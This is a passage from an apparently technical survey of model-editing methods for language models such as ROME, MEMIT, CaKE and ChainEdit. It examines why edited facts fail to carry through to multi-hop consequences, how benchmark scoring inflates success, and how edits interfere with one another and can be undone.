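The reported gap between direct questions about an edited fact and questions about its consequences is as large as 24%, but there are several reasons not to rely on this number.

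The edits barely worked. All the models were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. After ROME's edits, GPT-2 medium scored 16.4 out of 100 for word overlap with the expected answers to direct questions, and 8.7 on questions about consequences. On questions from MQuAKE, none of the three model sizes answered even the direct questions exactly. Other studies find that ROME installs most of its edits, so a score of zero suggests a problem with the setup, such as how the models had to format their answers. If an edit doesn't install a fact, the test can't measure whether the fact's consequences would follow.

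Many of the rules are not entailments either. In the paper's main example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, and the benchmark's correct answer is that her husband's nationality changes too. Married people often share a nationality, but they need not. A rule-mining program finds patterns that usually hold in the data, and such a pattern should make a model somewhat more confident that the husband is Australian. Whether the model's confidence changes by the right amount is a question for the Bayesian standard, since a test with one right answer can't measure it.

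One of the stranger mined rules is that if two things have the same thumbnail image, the first has the second as its primary topic. Given this rule and some facts about the astronomer Carl Sagan, the language model produced the question "What is Carl Sagan's occupation?" with the answer "author". The answer is true but doesn't follow from the rule, and an edit to where Sagan worked wouldn't change it. Another question wrongly has Sagan studying at Cornell University, where he taught, instead of the University of Chicago. The approach could produce tests for any subject with little effort, but someone would have to remove the rules with exceptions and check that each answer depends on the edit.

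### How scoring inflates success

The multi-hop scores look especially poor next to the near-perfect scores for the edited facts, but part of that gap comes from how researchers usually score direct questions.

A language model normally writes one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Many editing tests instead use a shortcut called teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester gives the model the question together with the correct answer and reads its prediction for every answer token in a single pass.

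Suppose the correct answer is "Rishi Sunak" and the edited model would begin its answer with "Boris". Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first token wrong but is then given "Rishi" anyway, and it easily predicts "Sunak". A test that scores each token separately gives half credit to a model that would have named the wrong prime minister.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of teacher forcing by changing only that part of the test. Every method scored lower when it had to produce the answer by itself, and the weaker methods lost the most. Teacher forcing therefore raises every method's score and narrows the gaps between them.

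Other tests check only the first token, so an edit counts as a success even if the model gets the rest of the answer wrong. Park and Jo found that LLaMA 3 represents 20,534 of the 20,877 target answers in CounterFact, a widely used set of false edits, as a single token. A method could therefore do well on CounterFact even if it is poor at installing longer answers.

These shortcuts mostly affect the scores for edited facts and for locality. RippleEdits is lenient in another way. It lets the model write up to 20 tokens and accepts the answer if the right name appears anywhere in the text, so a reply that names both the old and the new object would pass.

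### Less certain after one edit

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, give an example of what first-token scoring can miss. They edited a model to believe that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. Before the edit, the model correctly answered that Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors. After it, the model answered that Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still received perfect scores for success and locality.

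To look for such damage more widely, they asked each question in several equivalent wordings and sampled several answers to each one. They measured how much the answers varied when the wording stayed the same and how much they varied between wordings, and averaged the two to get an uncertainty U. They then calculated the relative change:

ΔU = (U after − U before) / U before.

A single edit increased uncertainty in every tested combination of model, method and dataset, by between 12% and 87%. For ROME on Llama 2 7B, the increase was 57% on one dataset and 12% on another. The newer AlphaEdit also increased uncertainty, by 24% to 49% on LLaMA 3 8B. IKE, which puts the edit and some worked examples in the prompt and changes no weights, increased it by 16% to 79%.

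The IKE result complicates Gu and colleagues' preferred explanation, that changing weights interferes with other knowledge, because IKE doesn't change weights. A false claim in the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training, so some loss of certainty is reasonable. Liu and colleagues saw a similar drop when they put bare edits in a prompt. Higher uncertainty shows that an edit has not been integrated into a consistent set of beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the editing method or the requested edit caused the problem.

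Gu and colleagues checked the measure against human judgment on only 20 main questions and their related questions. People rated the answers from 0 to 5 before and after editing by three methods. Averaged over the three types of question, ratings fell by 0.43 for AlphaEdit, 0.60 for ROME and 0.68 for MEMIT. ROME had the lowest final ratings and the largest increase in uncertainty, but its average rating was already about a point lower than the others before any edit, and MEMIT's ratings fell more. The measure seems to detect that editing does damage, but these data don't show that it can rank methods by how much damage they do.

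### Forward failures and an untested backward problem

The evidence against weight edits is strong for the forward problem. An edited GPT-J fails on MQuAKE even when it can recall each fact in the chain, when no other edits can interfere, and when a correct answer to any of three phrasings counts. RippleEdits, which uses different questions and excludes unsuccessful edits, still shows large gaps. Correcting the benchmarks' known errors would change the size of the failure but is unlikely to remove it. An edit to a model's weights therefore doesn't behave like an update to a stored table.

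It is less clear how far these results extend to current models. The largest model with edited weights in these studies has 20 billion parameters, and none of the edited models was trained to reason at length before answering. Step-by-step reasoning more than doubled ROME's score on the invented cases in MQuAKE, so a model that reasons this way by default might get more entailed facts right after an edit.

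The benchmarks provide almost no evidence about the backward problem, in which someone edits a derived fact. MQuAKE changes individual links and then tests the whole chain. It never tests which link changes when a method installs a new answer for the whole chain. Its expected answers also keep all the other links as they are in Wikidata. James Watt died in 1819, so making him the creator of *WALL-E* might reasonably change when he lived and who employed him, but the expected answer for his employer is still the University of Glasgow. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues also apply their rules only from an edited fact to a conclusion.

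RippleEdits does edit a derived fact, although it doesn't treat it as one. Siblings are people who share a parent, so "Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling" follows from facts about their parents. Considering only mothers, the request has two simple translations:

- Carminowe gets Prince's mother. Prince's mother and his existing siblings stay the same.
- Prince gets Carminowe's mother. Tyka Nelson then shares at most a father with him.

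Cohen and colleagues endorse both translations. Their example of relation specificity requires Prince's mother to stay the same, which fits the first. But their rule for generating test questions fits the second, because it says that when a person gains a new sibling, the sibling's mother becomes that person's mother too. If this rule were applied to both siblings using the facts from before the edit, they would swap mothers and still not share one.

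The edit request doesn't say whose parents should stay fixed, so a model that chose either translation and applied it consistently would have coherent beliefs. But it would pass only if the test's expected answers were based on the same translation.

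## Why weight edits stop short and which repairs help

An edited model can recall a new fact and still fail to use it when reasoning through a chain of facts. This could be a limit of storing facts in weights, or a fault in how current methods choose and make the change. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which produced most of the weight-edit scores so far, all use an approach called locate-then-edit, which finds the layers where a fact seems to be stored and computes a small change to them.

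### A layer treated as a lookup table

A language model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Locate-then-edit methods treat the last matrix of a feed-forward part, W, as a table that maps a key k to a value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the token's vector. In the running example, the key comes from the last token of "United Kingdom", and the value helps later layers produce "Boris Johnson" when the question is about the head of government.

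To choose a layer, researchers replace its activity with activity from a different input and measure how much the answer changes. ROME then looks for a new matrix Ŵ that sends the subject's key k\* to a new value v\*, one that makes the model answer "Rishi Sunak". Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition*, write the problem as

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*,

where the columns of K and V are the keys and values that the layer already stores. The solution is

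Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The added term is a rank-one matrix, which is why the method is called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C records which directions the stored keys use most, and its inverse reduces the change along those directions.

This is a rule of least change, applied to vectors instead of facts. Under the objective, the layer should keep its old value for every other key, including any key that leads to a memorized answer such as "Carrie Johnson" for the prime minister's spouse. No term in the objective accounts for what follows from the new fact.

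MEMIT extends ROME to many edits at once. It solves one least-squares problem for the whole batch and spreads the change over a range of layers.

AlphaEdit adds a guarantee for other knowledge. Let K₀ hold the keys that an editor wants to protect, and let P be a projection matrix for which PK₀ = 0. An update of the form ΔP then has no effect on any protected key. As Huang and colleagues restate the method, it chooses Δ to minimize

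‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖²,

where K₁ holds the keys for the new edits, R the changes that their values need, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits. The first term installs the new facts, the second protects the earlier edits, and the third keeps the update small.

Protecting K₀ resembles holding a complement constant in a database. But a database designer chooses a complement based on what the data mean, while AlphaEdit protects whatever K₀ contains. If K₀ includes the key for a memorized answer that the edit has made false, the projection preserves that false answer.

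### Looking up the second fact too late

Suppose someone asks an edited model who heads the government of the country that Manchester is in. In the account that Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, give of such questions, a model that answers in a single pass works in three stages:

1. In early layers, it works out "United Kingdom" at the last token of "the country that Manchester is in".
2. In middle layers, it moves this result to the last token of the whole question.
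3. In later layers, it looks up the head of government there.

ROME's edit sits in an early layer and takes effect only when that layer receives the key for "United Kingdom". The question doesn't contain those words, and by the time the model has identified the country and has to retrieve its leader, the edited layer has already run. The later layers still associate the United Kingdom with Johnson. If the question instead asks who is married to the British prime minister, the model has to retrieve the edited fact first, so an early edit is in the right place.

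Methods that edit late layers have the opposite weakness. Yao and colleagues report that WISE, which adds parameters to a late layer, did worse when the edited fact came first in the chain, while ROME did worse when the edited fact came second.

Researchers tested whether models work in these stages by replacing the representation of the intermediate entity at the last token. For example, in a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced "France" with "China" and expected the answer "Renminbi". The answer changed as expected in 85% of cases with Llama 3 8B and 97% with Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing the relation, such as "currency" with "capital", worked in only about 55% of cases.

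The same problem affects models that nobody has edited. On questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, Yao and colleagues detected the intermediate entity at the last token in 68% of cases, first at layer 13 of 32 on average. When the model had stored both facts but never used the second one in a combined question, they detected the entity in only 18% of cases, first at layer 21 on average. Copying it to the last token by hand repaired many of these failures. An editing method can therefore install a fact perfectly and still leave the model poor at combining it with other facts.

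The explanation goes back to 2024 work by Eden Biran and colleagues, who called the problem "hopping too late". In January 2026, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tested this explanation by placing 240 first-hop and 359 second-hop edits at different depths in the 28-layer GPT-J. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last column, based on 100 CounterFact edits, shows how often the model still preferred the old object for other subjects for which that object is correct.

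| Layers edited | Two-hop answer, edited fact first | Two-hop answer, edited fact second | Unedited first fact, edited fact second | Other subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 69.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 77.4 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 70.9 | 50.8 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 62.7 | 16.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 50.1 | 17.0 |

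The results for single layers fit the explanation, since early edits work better for the first fact and late edits for the second. But even the best position gives a low score. After a first-fact edit at layer 5, GPT-J correctly answered 92.5% of direct questions about the edited fact and 90.8% of those about the other fact. If the two results were independent, it would have answered both questions correctly in about 84% of cases, but it answered only 28.3% of the combined questions correctly. Layer order accounts for much of the difference between 28.3% and 3.9%, but most of the failures have some other cause.

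Edits at later layers also depend more on exact wording. The similarity between a subject's keys in an original prompt and in a paraphrase fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. ROME's update responds to one key, so a late-layer edit often doesn't change the answer to a rephrased question. After edits at layer 20, GPT-J gave the new answer to fewer than a third of rephrased questions about the edited fact.

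The paper's remedy, redundant editing, writes the same fact into several layers. With six copies, the average of the two accuracies rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. Accuracy rose only on questions where the edited fact comes second, and it fell on the others.

Much of the gain may come from the model naming the new object too readily, rather than from better reasoning. When the edited fact is second, the new object is the final answer, so a model with this habit will score well. The last column suggests this happened. After six copies, the model usually preferred the new object even for subjects nobody had edited, and its text also became far more repetitive.

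When a question uses the edited fact as its first step, the new object is only an intermediate answer, but the paper found that the model often gave it in place of the final answer. The test removed the intermediate answer from the model's output and counted how many more questions the model then got right. These extra correct answers were 3% of the total for the unedited model, 30% after an edit at layer 5, and 56% after six copies.

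The stages also overlap more than the explanation implies. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, studied attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, in GPT-2 Large. Of the 54 heads with a clear effect, 14 mainly affected the intermediate entity, 9 mainly affected the final answer, and 31 affected both. The median layer, out of 36, was 23 for the first group and 31 for the second. An editor therefore can't pick one layer as the boundary between the two lookups.

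Layer order helps explain why step-by-step reasoning more than doubled ROME's score on MQuAKE. Once the model has written "United Kingdom" in its reasoning, the next lookup starts from those words in the early layers, where the edit is.

### Facts that change together

Weight edits also change answers that should stay the same. The formula for ROME's update shows how. After an edit, the value for any other key kⱼ changes by p × (v\* − Wk\*), where

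p = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀkⱼ / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*.

Suppose for simplicity that C is the identity matrix, the edited fact has the key (1, 0) and another fact has the key (0.6, 0.8). Then p = 0.6, and the other fact's value receives 60% of the change meant for the edited fact. A fact with the key (0, 1) would have p = 0, and its value would stay the same.

An edit avoids such interference only if the edited key is at right angles to all the others after C rescales them. This is impossible when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair among 128 facts in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, among others. They found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. Facts were closer to right angles in larger models. The interference adds up over successive edits,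 and Hu and colleagues see this as the basic reason ROME and MEMIT ruin a model after dozens or hundreds of edits.

This derivation is exact for the edited layer, but the effect on the final answer also depends on every later layer. Two other measures are meant to predict that effect directly. GradSim compares the directions in which the weights would have to change to make each of two facts more likely. CLaRE compares the model's internal vectors for the two facts' subjects at the last layer that causal tests link to stored facts.

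Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) introduced CLaRE in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* and compared the two measures on 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models. They edited one fact in each pair and measured how far the model's output changed for the other. The table gives rank correlations between the predicted and measured changes, where 1 would mean that a measure ranked all the pairs correctly. The ranges cover five editing methods and two ways of measuring the change.

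| Model | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.92 |
| GPT-J | 0.51–0.69 | 0.80–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.88 |

CLaRE was also 2.7 times as fast, because it needs no gradients. But Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of changes, which makes high correlations easier to obtain than with random pairs. They also reported lower correlations for Llama 3 when comparing layers (0.62 to 0.71) than in their main results (0.80 to 0.88).

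CLaRE was applied to 11,427 facts. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. One cluster of similar facts covered 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. An edit to one person's citizenship could therefore disturb facts about hundreds of people who have no logical connection to it.

Neither measure distinguishes wanted changes from unwanted ones. Huang and colleagues studied the two separately in GPT-J. Facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key, especially if those keys were also close to each other. For facts that should have changed, a moderately close key helped, but a very close one could hurt if the two facts needed different new values. A gradient-based measure, like GradSim, predicted wanted changes better than damage.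 An editor could use these measures to decide which facts to check after an edit, but would need another source for the right answers.

### Supplying a list of consequences

Rules can provide those answers. *ChainEdit* works out some consequences of an edit in advance and edits them into the model along with it:

1. A program searches Wikidata for relations, or chains of relations, that often connect the same entities. This gave 3,120 candidate rules.
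2. A language model judges how generally each rule holds. About 180 remained.
3. When an edit arrives, the system applies the matching rules and asks the model for any missing entity.
4. A standard method, such as MEMIT, installs the original fact and the derived ones together.

The paper's main example has the same structure as the running example. It uses the rule that the first lady is the president's spouse, so editing who is president triggers a second edit to who is first lady.

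On RippleEdits' popular entities, ChainEdit raised MEMIT's score for logical generalization with Llama 3 8B from 18.6% to 58.7%. The score for questions that combine several facts rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. ChainEdit mined its rules for the benchmark's own relations, such as nationality and kinship, so many of the logical-generalization questions probably test facts that it has just written into the model. Questions that combine several facts also depend on other facts.

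Another of the paper's tests added the missing intermediate facts to the prompt. For a model edited with a variant of MEMIT and no derived edits, this raised the score on combined questions from 33.2% to 68.4%, but raised logical generalization only from 19.3% to 33.1%. The edited model could often combine its new fact with one in the prompt, but it seldom applied an unstated rule.

When someone gains a sibling, ChainEdit faces the same ambiguity as RippleEdits does with Prince's parents. The system can store a rule for each translation, but a user or another program must choose between them. Each rule produces a new triple, so none can express that a derived fact has become unknown.

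Joint neighborhood optimization, which Huang and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses a second list as well. It takes the facts that should change, which it derives with ChainEdit's procedure, and nearby facts that should stay the same, such as the country's capital and currency. It then chooses new values v for all the changing facts together by minimizing

Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ\* | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

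The first term makes each value produce its new object oᵢ\*. The second limits how far each value moves, and the limit is stronger when the value's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of a fact to keep (a high dᵢ). The third keeps two values close together if their keys are close (a high sᵢⱼ), because one matrix can't easily send similar keys to very different values. AlphaEdit's projection then installs the result.

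Each part contributed to the scores with Llama 3 8B. Without the third term, accuracy on combined questions fell from 58.2% to 47.4%. Without the second, accuracy on other facts about the same subject fell from 72.4% to 56.1%.

The method can also refuse an edit, leaving the model unchanged if the values it finds don't produce the intended answers. This happened for about 4% of requests. Such a refusal shows only that the optimization didn't find suitable values, whereas a refusal under a constant complement shows that the request is impossible.

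Huang and colleagues built the lists without using any of RippleEdits' questions or answers. But the rules yield the kinds of consequences that the benchmark tests, so the lists and the questions probably overlap. They also point out that two updates can agree on every listed fact and differ on an unlisted one, so matching a finite list doesn't guarantee that the unlisted facts are right. They suggest holding some consequences back from the editor to test how far an edit spreads, which would measure coherence much better than the current scores do.

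### Practicing with the new fact

CaKE supplies no real consequences. It trains the model on short exercises that require the new fact, using details invented for the purpose. For the running example, the exercises might look like these:

- **The edited fact comes second:** "The Spanish delegation wears red and the British delegation wears green. Who heads the government of the country in green?"
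- **The edited fact comes first:** "In a book about politicians, Rishi Sunak appears on page 6 and Angela Merkel on page 72. On which page does the British head of government appear?"

The model also trains on plain statements of the fact. CaKE uses LoRA in every layer, so training can store the fact in whichever layers the exercises require. The colors and page numbers are unrelated to the test questions, so the exercises don't give away the answers.

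Yao and colleagues tested CaKE on 3,000 invented cases from MQuAKE and on its cases where facts really changed. The table gives multi-hop accuracy in percent. IFMET is a version of locate-then-edit that changes both early and late layers, and the LoRA row gives results for training on the new facts without exercises.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, invented | Llama 3 8B, real | Llama 3 70B, invented | Llama 3 70B, real |
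|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.5 | 8.4 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 10.0 | 3.7 | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 8.5 | 1.0 | – | – |
| IFMET | 36.5 | 46.1 | – | – |
| LoRA | 24.6 | 66.0 | 50.2 | 90.6 |
| CaKE | 57.1 | 81.4 | 63.3 | 94.6 |

IFMET's lead over MEMIT is more evidence that layer order matters. More surprisingly, LoRA training on the bare facts was enough for the 70B model to answer half of the invented cases and nine tenths of the real ones. Some failures of weight editing therefore seem to come from using small models and changing only a narrow part of them.

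After editing with CaKE, Llama 3 8B also correctly answered 90% of the single-step questions behind the invented cases, so it probably wasn't just repeating the new object everywhere. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, but these tests would miss damage to facts close to the edit.

### Editing along a circuit

Zhao and colleagues' method, MCircKE, first finds the circuit for a question, meaning the connections inside the model that matter most to the answer. To find it, the method compares the model's activity on two prompts that differ only in their subject. For example, one prompt might be about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and the other about the head of state of Lionel Messi's. The method scores each connection by how much it contributes to the difference in answers and keeps the top few thousand. It then trains the model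 on the new fact, changing only the components in that circuit.

Multi-hop accuracy depends on which components are trained. In a test on 1,000 MQuAKE cases with GPT-2 Large, training along the circuit gave 67.7% multi-hop accuracy. Training the whole model gave 39.3%, training only the feed-forward parts gave 26.0%, and training the same number of random connections gave 15.1%.

But to find the circuit, the method needs a prompt that chains together the facts behind the test question. The prompt gives the method the chain it will have to complete, though not the new answer. Someone editing a model's belief about who is prime minister can't list every such chain in advance. Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different cases overlap far more than chance would predict. An editor might therefore be able to reuse one circuit for many questions, but they have not yet tested this.

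The scores also need independent checks, because two papers rank CaKE and ROME in opposite orders. On 3,000 MQuAKE cases with Qwen2.5 7B, Zhao and colleagues report 46.2% for their own method, 39.0% for ROME and 35.4% for CaKE. Yao and colleagues report 63.1% for CaKE and 8.8% for ROME with the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

Zhao and colleagues also report 98.9% on MQuAKE's real changes with GPT-2 Large, which has only 774 million parameters. A model that repeated the new object would score well on every question where the edited fact comes last, and the two general question sets they used to test unrelated knowledge would not detect this.

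### What each repair must be given

The table compares what the four repairs require and achieve. The ChainEdit and joint optimization scores are for logical generalization on RippleEdits, and the other two are for multi-hop questions from MQuAKE.

| Repair | What someone must supply | Model | Score, with comparison | Does the supplied material cover the test questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainEdit | Rules for each relation | Llama 3 8B | 58.7 (MEMIT alone: 18.6) | Probably many of them |
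| Joint optimization | Facts to change and facts to keep | Llama 3 8B | 72.1 (AlphaEdit with the same facts: 60.5) | Probably many of them |
| CaKE | Exercises for each relation | Llama 3 8B | 57.1 (LoRA: 24.6) | No |
| Circuit-based editing | The chain of facts behind each question | GPT-J | 59.3 (ROME: 23.2) | The chain, but not the new answer |

ChainEdit and joint optimization work much like a database that refreshes its stored views. The rules serve as the view definitions, and the editor uses them to compute each derived fact and write it into the weights. This may be enough for a relation with a few predictable consequences, such as a leader's spouse. But it updates only the consequences covered by a rule and leaves the model's other memorized answers unchanged. As with training on documents, the work has to be repeated when the prime minister next changes.

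CaKE is the best evidence that weight edits can extend to a fact's consequences, since its exercises contain none of the consequences tested. Together with the 70B LoRA results, it suggests that the failure isn't inherent in storing facts in weights. But CaKE with the 70B model still missed more than a third of the invented cases, and it can't identify which memorized answers an edit has made obsolete.

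Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, instead keep the edited facts in an external memory, as MeLLo does. Unlike MeLLo, they first train the model, once, to reason step by step from the edits it retrieves. Their training data includes 2,000 cases from MQuAKE, which is also one of their test sets, so their MQuAKE results are weaker evidence than their results on benchmarks not used in training.

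## Criteria for a coherent edit and limits of the database comparison

An edit can pass a multi-hop test and still be incoherent in other ways. Together, the five views of coherence give eight criteria that a tester can check and two more that are open to dispute.

Existing benchmarks cover some of these criteria. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the benchmarks into tests of whether an edit's consequences follow and tests of whether other facts stay the same. Its list includes two benchmarks from *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). ConflictEdit makes pairs of logically connected edits, and RoundEdit changes a fact and then changes it back.

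In the table, M is the model before the edit, and B and B′ are the sets of claims it believes before and after. The requested claim is p, C is the set of constraints, and P and P′ are the model's credences before and after. Eₐ(M) is the model after edit a. Unless a row gives a different request, the edit replaces Johnson with Sunak as prime minister.

| Criterion | Formal statement | Test question and right answer | Existing benchmark |
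|---|---|---|---|
| The requested fact holds | p ∈ B′ | Who is the British prime minister? Rishi Sunak | Nearly all |
| An edit to what the model already believes changes nothing | If p ∈ B, then B′ = B | Someone enters Johnson while the model already names him. Does any answer change? No | None known |
| Stated constraints hold | B′ and C are consistent | Someone records that Johnson is married to Murty. Who is Sunak's wife? Not Murty | Partly: ConflictEdit |
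| Entailed facts change | If q follows from B′, then q ∈ B′ | Who is married to the prime minister? Akshata Murty | MQuAKE, RippleEdits |
| Beliefs that have lost all support go | If every justification for q uses a claim outside B′, then q ∉ B′ | Does Johnson live in Downing Street? No, or unknown | None known for edited weights |
| Independent facts stay | If q is independent of p, then q ∈ B′ exactly when q ∈ B | Who is married to Johnson? Carrie Johnson | Locality tests, RippleEdits |
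| Where several translations fit, the requester declares a choice or the model stays uncertain | If B₁, …, Bₙ are the results that fit the request and the declaration, then B′ = B₁ ∩ … ∩ Bₙ | Someone enters only that the prime minister's spouse is Murty. Who is prime minister? Sunak if marriages are fixed, otherwise uncertain | Partly: EvEdit |
| Credences on likely consequences shift by the right amount | P′(q) = P(q given p) | How likely is it that Murty lives in Downing Street? Much likelier than before, but not certain | Hase and colleagues' artificial world |
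| Disputed: an edit can be undone | If b reverses a, then E_b(Eₐ(M)) = M | Someone enters Sunak, then Johnson again. Are all the answers as they were? Yes | RoundEdit |
| Disputed: the order of edits doesn't matter | E_b(Eₐ(M)) = Eₐ(E_b(M)) | Someone enters a new prime minister and a new capital, in either order. Do the final answers differ? No | None known |

Even the first criterion is not fully tested. Hase and colleagues point out that almost all tests change a true answer to a false one, although earlier work found that correcting a model's mistakes is harder than inserting falsehoods.

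The second criterion falls outside the usual definition of editing. Hsueh and colleagues, for example, define an edit query as one that the model currently gets wrong, so tests that follow this definition exclude facts the model already believes. Weight edits would probably often fail a test that included them. ROME chooses a new value that makes the requested answer more probable, and its formula leaves the weights unchanged only if that value equals the old one. *CollabEdit* (2024) comes close to such a test by repeating the same edits. It finds that the residual, the gap between a layer's current output and the output that an edit needs, shows whether the edit is already in place. An editor could measure this gap first and skip edits where it is small.

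ConflictEdit shows that whether a second edit overrides the first depends heavily on the form of the request. When Li and colleagues edited the same fact in GPT-J twice, the model gave the newer answer a higher probability than the older one in 99.8% of cases with ROME and 99.6% with MEMIT. They then made the second edit from the other side of the relation, for example by giving Marie a new husband, Jacques, and then giving Jacques a new wife. A database with a symmetry constraint would have changed both rows. In the version of this test that they call implicit, ROME and MEMIT never made the newer fact more probable than the older one, and the best of the four methods did so in only 6.4% of cases.

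Another part of the benchmark has an undeclared complement. One edit makes French the language of *Hamlet*, and the next makes German the language Shakespeare wrote in. The expected answer is that *Hamlet* is in German, which holds Shakespeare's authorship fixed. A model could also restore consistency by dropping the fact that he wrote the play, but the benchmark counts that as damage. In GPT-J, the probability of linking facts like this one fell by 81% with ROME and 65% with MEMIT. The drop is more likely to come from interference than from a reasoned revision, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

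*Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that several edits can also have consequences together that none of them has alone. If one edit changes who the prime minister is and another records whom the new prime minister married, both are needed to determine who the prime minister's spouse is. This is another reason, besides the conflicts in MQuAKE, to work out the expected answers from all the edits together.

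### Many edits in a row

A database makes its thousandth update as accurately as its first, but weight edits interfere with one another. *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) measured the norm, or overall size, of an edited weight matrix in Llama 2 7B. With MEMIT, the norm rose from 117 before editing to 122 after 100 edits, 6,307 after 500 and 9,291 after 1,000. With ROME, it reached 269 after 100 edits.

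In *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline in success over long sequences of edits to the kind of accumulating interference that Hu and colleagues described. The table shows strict and lenient success rates for three methods after a long sequence of edits to GPT-2 XL. RECT discards part of each update to reduce interference.

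| Method | New answer is the model's top prediction | New answer is more probable than the old one |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.5% | 53.9% |
| MEMIT | 25.7% | 67.8% |
| RECT | 56.8% | 88.3% |

ROME's 53.9% is close to chance for a comparison between two answers, so the lenient measure hides an almost complete failure. Cao and colleagues report that their own method, which keeps successive changes nearly perpendicular to each other, improved editing performance by 16.8% over the strongest earlier method.

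Methods that keep edits separate hold up better as edits accumulate. In *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark that includes sequential editing, ROME declined most and AlphaEdit declined less. GRACE, which adds a lookup component to one layer, hardly declined, but it did little better than the unedited model on related questions such as paraphrases. SERAC, which retrieves edits from a memory and is trained in advance to apply them, did well on both sequential editing and related questions.

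Some order effects come from the way weight edits store facts. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that the first edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit had the same subject than when it had a different one. ROME's formula suggests why. It derives the key from the subject, so edits to the United Kingdom's head of government and to its capital use nearly the same key, and the later edit can replace the value that the earlier one needs. A table of triples would store these facts in separate rows.

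Results also depend on when an edit's consequences are installed. *K-Edit* (2025) installs related facts in addition to the main edit. Installing them after the main edit, rather than at the same time, raised the score from 12.6 to 14.5 in one comparison and from 12.7 to 17.0 in another. Neither study made the same edits in both orders and compared the resulting models, as the criterion requires.

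Order independence is a reasonable requirement only for edits to different facts. If someone enters Truss as prime minister and then Sunak, the later edit must replace the earlier one. Even when the facts are different, the effect of an edit reporting a new marriage can depend on who is in office at the time.

### Undoing an edit

The closest principle in belief revision is the recovery postulate, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. It requires that someone who gives up a belief and then regains it also regains every belief lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most debated postulate in the field and gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. A reliable source later reports that she did have one. The postulate would restore the belief that she had both a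 son and a daughter, which is unreasonable because the novel was the only evidence for either.

The running example has a similar problem. Recording a marriage between Johnson and Murty ends two other marriages. A second request that changes Johnson's wife back to Carrie Johnson ends the new marriage but doesn't restore Murty's marriage to Sunak. To restore the original state, the system needs a record of what the first edit changed. *OneEdit* (2024) keeps such a record for weight edits by storing the parameters of each edit, so it can remove an earlier edit before making a new one to the same fact.

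RoundEdit measures what happens without a record. It uses questions with several right answers, such as which awards someone has received. Li and colleagues replaced one right answer with a wrong one and then reversed the edit. With ROME on GPT-J, the second edit succeeded in more than 99% of cases, but 67% of the other right answers ended up less probable than at the start. That figure was 79% when the wrong answer was unlike the right ones. Both percentages probably overstate the damage, because they include any decrease, however small, and making one answer more probable leaves less probability for the others.

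Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, undid edits without the original weights or any information about the edit. They split the edited matrix into components and deleted the largest ones, reasoning that an edit must be prominent in the matrix to take effect. The table gives results for 310 separate ROME edits at the best setting for each model. They compared only the first token of each answer.

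| Model | Original answer returned | Edited answer remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing an edit was easier than restoring what it had replaced. With Llama 3, about 14% of cases ended with neither answer.

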